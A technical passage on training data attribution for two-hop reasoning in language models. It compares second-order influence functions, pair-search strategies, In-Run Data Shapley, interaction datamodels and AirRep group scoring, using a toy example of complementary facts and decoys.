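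Basu and colleagues leave out the term that matters here. They multiply their second-order parameter change by ∇F, which treats the answer's score as linear in the parameters. In the two-parameter model, their formula correctly moves a and b from 1 to 0 but still predicts a fall of 2. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the derivation to higher orders but omits the same term, on the grounds that the parameter shift typically captures the dominant second-order effects. That may be true for many groups of documents, but two facts that the model multiplies together are a clear exception.

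### Putting the estimated parameters into the model

Koh and colleagues include the curvature of the score in their error analysis and describe a simple remedy. The experimenter uses influence functions to estimate the parameters after removal, then runs the model with those parameters instead of extending a straight line from the current score. In the example, the estimate is a = b = 0, so a × b = 0. The remedy improved their predictions of test loss but required more computation.

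The same idea gives an estimate of the interaction without a second derivative:

F(θ) − F(θ − v₁) − F(θ − v₂) + F(θ − v₁ − v₂)

These four evaluations imitate the four training runs. They include all of the curvature in the answer's score but none of the interaction through the training loss.

Running the model also avoids a serious problem with the choice of score. Suppose the probability of "Showing" is 0.03 + 0.77ab, so it is 80% with both facts and 3% if either is missing. The table compares the mixed derivative at a = b = 1 with the interaction that actual removal would produce.

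| Score | Mixed derivative | Interaction from removal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Log-probability | 0.04 | 3.28 |
| Log-odds | 18.7 | 4.86 |

The mixed derivative is right for the probability, almost zero for the log-probability, and nearly four times too large for the log-odds. It is almost zero for the log-probability because the logarithm of a × b is log a + log b, which has no interaction term. Since the loss is the negative log-probability, an experimenter who differentiated it twice could conclude that the two documents were unrelated. The four evaluations give the correct interaction in all three rows. If the log-odds were proportional to a × b, the mixed derivative would be right for the log-odds and wrong for the other two. Nobody can know in advance how a real network behaves.

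The Gauss-Newton approximation, the standard replacement for the Hessian, is reasonable for H but not for F″. It would discard the second derivative of the model's output, which is the entire interaction in a × b. If F is the negative loss and both documents raise the output, the remaining part has the wrong sign. The experimenter therefore needs the exact F″. Automatic differentiation can multiply F″ by a vector without storing the matrix, using a few times the computation of an ordinary gradient.

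### Complementary facts and copies

The table compares document pairs that state complementary facts, pairs that repeat one fact, and a pair with one premise document and one decoy. All values are idealised, and the answer score is 1 when the model has both facts and 0 otherwise.

| Pair | Sum of single removal effects | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-hop and second-hop documents | 2 | 1 | 1 |
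| The only two copies of the second-hop document | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Second-hop document and "Russ is allergic to walnuts." | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Summing the two documents' individual influences overestimates their joint influence when they state complementary facts and underestimates it when they are copies. This fits the results of Koh and colleagues, whose groups mostly contained similar examples and whose predictions were mostly too low.

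The effect of removing both documents is also a poor way to rank pairs. It is 1 in every row of the table because removing the second-hop document eliminates the answer, whatever else the experimenter removes. A pair search should therefore rank pairs by their interaction. The group-selection procedure of Basu and colleagues looks for the group with the largest total influence, which would not single out the premise documents. They also compared the selected groups using their own second-order formula rather than by retraining, so that test is weak evidence that the groups mattered most.

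The negative interaction between copies arises through the training loss. Sun and colleagues approximate a document's curvature by the product of its gradient with itself. If we apply this to the mixed derivative and ignore T, the training-loss part becomes

−(s₁ + s₂) × k

where s₁ and s₂ are the documents' single scores and k = g₁ᵀH⁻¹g₂ is the similarity of their gradients. Two helpful copies have similar gradients, so k is positive and the interaction is negative. Two premise documents about different facts may have almost unrelated gradients, which would make this part close to zero. A formula with only this part can thus recognise paraphrases, but it has nothing to say in favour of a complementary pair.

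The approximation is also poor for facts the model has learned well. In the earlier example with a single log-odds parameter, the squared gradient at a probability of 0.99 is about one hundredth of the true curvature, so two copies of such a fact would look almost independent.

Even with exact curvature, a second-order formula can badly underestimate the effect of removing all copies. Koh and colleagues derive a more accurate estimate for copies of one example in a linear model with two classes. If the copies together supply a share h of the curvature in their direction, the effect on the raw prediction is their summed influence divided by 1 − h. The factor 1/(1 − h) expands to 1 + h + h² + …, and the second-order formula keeps only the first two terms. At h = 0.9, the more accurate estimate is 10 times the sum, while the second-order estimate is only 1.9 times the sum. A model learns an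 invented fact almost entirely from its paraphrases, so h is probably high for the facts in a two-hop test. It is therefore still better to treat all the copies as one unit, so that a pair means two facts with all their paraphrases.

### The cost of searching pairs

A million documents make about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. Scoring a million pairs per second would take almost six days for one question. The main test, with about 314,000 documents, has 49 billion pairs and would take nearly 14 hours per question at that rate.

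One shortcut is to rank the documents individually, keep the top 1,000 and score only the 499,500 pairs among them, which would take half a second. If the first ranking puts "Russ is married to Hay" in 5,000th place, the search will miss the pair. The pair search's recall therefore can't exceed the first ranking's joint recall at 1,000. A shortlist that mixes text and gradient rankings would probably miss fewer pairs.

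Fixing one document and searching for its partner avoids much of this problem. Suppose the first ranking has found the second-hop document. The experimenter computes F″v₂ once and then scores every other document d by

partner score = (F″v₂)ᵀ v_d = −(F″v₂)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

This expression has the same form as an ordinary influence score, with F″v₂ in place of the gradient of the answer's score. If the experimenter has stored the documents' gradients, each search for a document's partner requires one extra product with F″, one with H⁻¹, and another pass over the stored gradients. Searching for partners of the ten highest-ranked documents in a corpus of a million would require computing about ten million scores.

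The method needs only one premise document near the top of the first ranking. If the second-hop document ranks near the top for 90 of 100 questions and the first-hop document for only 30, a perfect search for the partner document still gives a joint recall of at least 90%.

Second-order influence may also help with decoys. Suppose the score is F = ab + c, where c is a general tendency to answer "Showing". Suppose also that the first-hop document has a weaker effect than the second-hop document, as the earlier hypothesis about gradient methods suggests. The shifts below are invented.

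| Document | Shift in a, b, c | Single score | Partner score with the second-hop document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay was born in Showing. | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | Fixed document |
| Pim was born in Showing. | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Russ is married to Hay. | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When documents are ranked one at a time, the answer decoy ranks above the first-hop document. In the partner search, the decoy's score is zero, because raising c helps equally whether or not the model has learned where Hay was born. If the search started from the answer decoy by mistake, every partner score would be zero, which would be a useful warning.

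Real scores will not separate so cleanly. If F is a probability, the output formula makes all the things that raise the answer's score interact with one another, including c. The experimenter should therefore also try the partner search on the model's raw output for "Showing". Composed examples from other chains might also appear as partners. These would be legitimate, because the second-hop document's effect depends on the lookup skill the model learns from them. Subtracting average scores over similar questions, as before, should reduce their lead.

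Fixing one document and searching for its partner also makes the ranking less sensitive to underestimated shifts. Gradients on well-learned facts are very small, and the interaction multiplies two of them. If each document's estimated shift is a tenth of its true size, the estimated interaction is a hundredth of its true size. This makes comparisons unreliable between pairs with different degrees of shrinkage. In a partner search, the fixed document's shrinkage scales every candidate's score by the same factor, so only the candidates' own shrinkage can distort the ranking.

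Retraining is still needed. Both orders of influence worked poorly on even a small network, so it would be sensible to compare the estimated interactions with those from the four training runs on a few dozen chains before relying on the search.

### Interactions within a training step

In-Run Data Shapley, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the Shapley value to each training step separately and adds up the results. The second-order version can credit two documents for working together, and the calculation is short for ordinary gradient descent. If the step has size η, each document i in the batch moves the parameters by −ηgᵢ. To second order, the answer's score changes by

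−η Σᵢ ∇Fᵀgᵢ + ½η² Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢᵀF″gⱼ

Each pair of different documents appears twice in the double sum, so their shared contribution is η²gᵢᵀF″gⱼ, and the Shapley value gives each document half. This contribution includes the curvature of the answer's score, which the group formula leaves out. In the two-parameter model, suppose one step takes both a and b from 0 to 1. The first-order terms are zero because neither fact is useful at the start, and the second-order term gives each document 0.5 credit.

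Second-order influence requires both documents to be in the same batch. With 314,000 documents in random batches of 512, two particular documents share a batch about once in 600 passes over the data. When they are in different batches, the method has the same problem as TracIn and can give too much credit to the document whose fact the model learns later. An experimenter could put the premise documents in the same batch, but the result would then be weaker evidence about ordinary training.

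### Fitting interactions to retrained models

Interactions can also be measured by retraining instead of computing derivatives. A datamodel is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's output from the list of documents in its training set. Most datamodels are additive, but *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits one with interactions. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the training results, then extracts the strongest interactions from the trees.

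Their method relies on their observation that, in language models, a strong interaction between several inputs usually comes with strong effects from smaller subsets of those inputs. An answer that needs two documents fits this pattern. If each document is present in a random half of the runs, the answer is correct in half of the runs with the first-hop document and in none of the runs without it. A decision tree can therefore detect the first-hop document's effect before it splits on the second document. The method does worse on interactions without these smaller effects.

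Butler and colleagues applied it to 300,000 existing image classifiers, each trained on a random half of 50,000 small photographs. For 60 test images, they looked for the training images with the strongest interactions. Redundant groups, whose joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, tended to be near-duplicates. Synergistic groups, whose joint effect is larger than that sum, seemed to contribute complementary features. In the two-hop setting, redundant groups correspond to paraphrases and synergistic groups to premise documents. However, Butler and colleagues give only example images as evidence, with no accuracy figure, and they acknowledge that their rule for identifying synergy is imperfect. One group it labelled synergistic contained redundant pictures of birds.

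A shortlist of candidate facts makes the approach realistic, since training 300,000 language models for a two-hop test is impractical. Twenty facts form 190 pairs, and the experimenter could randomly include or exclude each fact, with all its paraphrases, in perhaps 1,000 small training runs. Any given pair would appear together in about 250 of them. The standard error of each pair's interaction would be about 4σ/√1,000, or 0.13σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs with the same two facts present or absent. The same runs can test hundreds of chains, as long as the chains share no facts. This design needs about 25 times as many runs as the basic forty-run test, but it can find a pair that the experimenter did not already suspect.

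### Learning to score groups

Sun and colleagues also train a separate model, AirRep, to predict the effect of a group of documents. They fine-tuned a language model with 500 million parameters on each of 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples, and recorded its loss on test questions. AirRep learns to turn each text into a vector so that the resulting group scores put the subsets in the right order. The score of a group is a weighted average of its members' similarities to the question:

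score(q, U) = Σ wᵢsᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(|sᵢ|)

where sᵢ is the inner product of the vectors for question q and document i. The weights add up to 1, so a few highly relevant documents can dominate a large group.

On four sets of fine-tuning data, AirRep's average linear datamodeling score was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient method. Replacing AirRep's weighted average with a plain one lowered its score to 0.20, so the weighting helps predict the effect of large random groups.

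The score can't identify a complementary pair, though, because it depends only on how similar each document is to the question and doesn't compare the documents with each other. Replacing the first-hop document with a decoy equally similar to the question would leave the pair's score unchanged. Averaging can also make a pair score lower than one of its documents alone. If the second-hop document's similarity is 2 and the first-hop document's is 0.5, the pair scores 1.73.

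Sun and colleagues derived higher-order weights that depend on the similarity between group members, but AirRep uses a simplified version without that dependence. A model that read both documents together might learn to detect that "Hay" occurs in both. It would need training examples in which the effect of one fact depends on another, and the results of the four training runs could supply them. Such a model might learn only to match names, so the experimenter should test it on chains where the shared name connects two facts that aren't needed to answer the question, such as Russ's marriage to Hay and Hay's cello.
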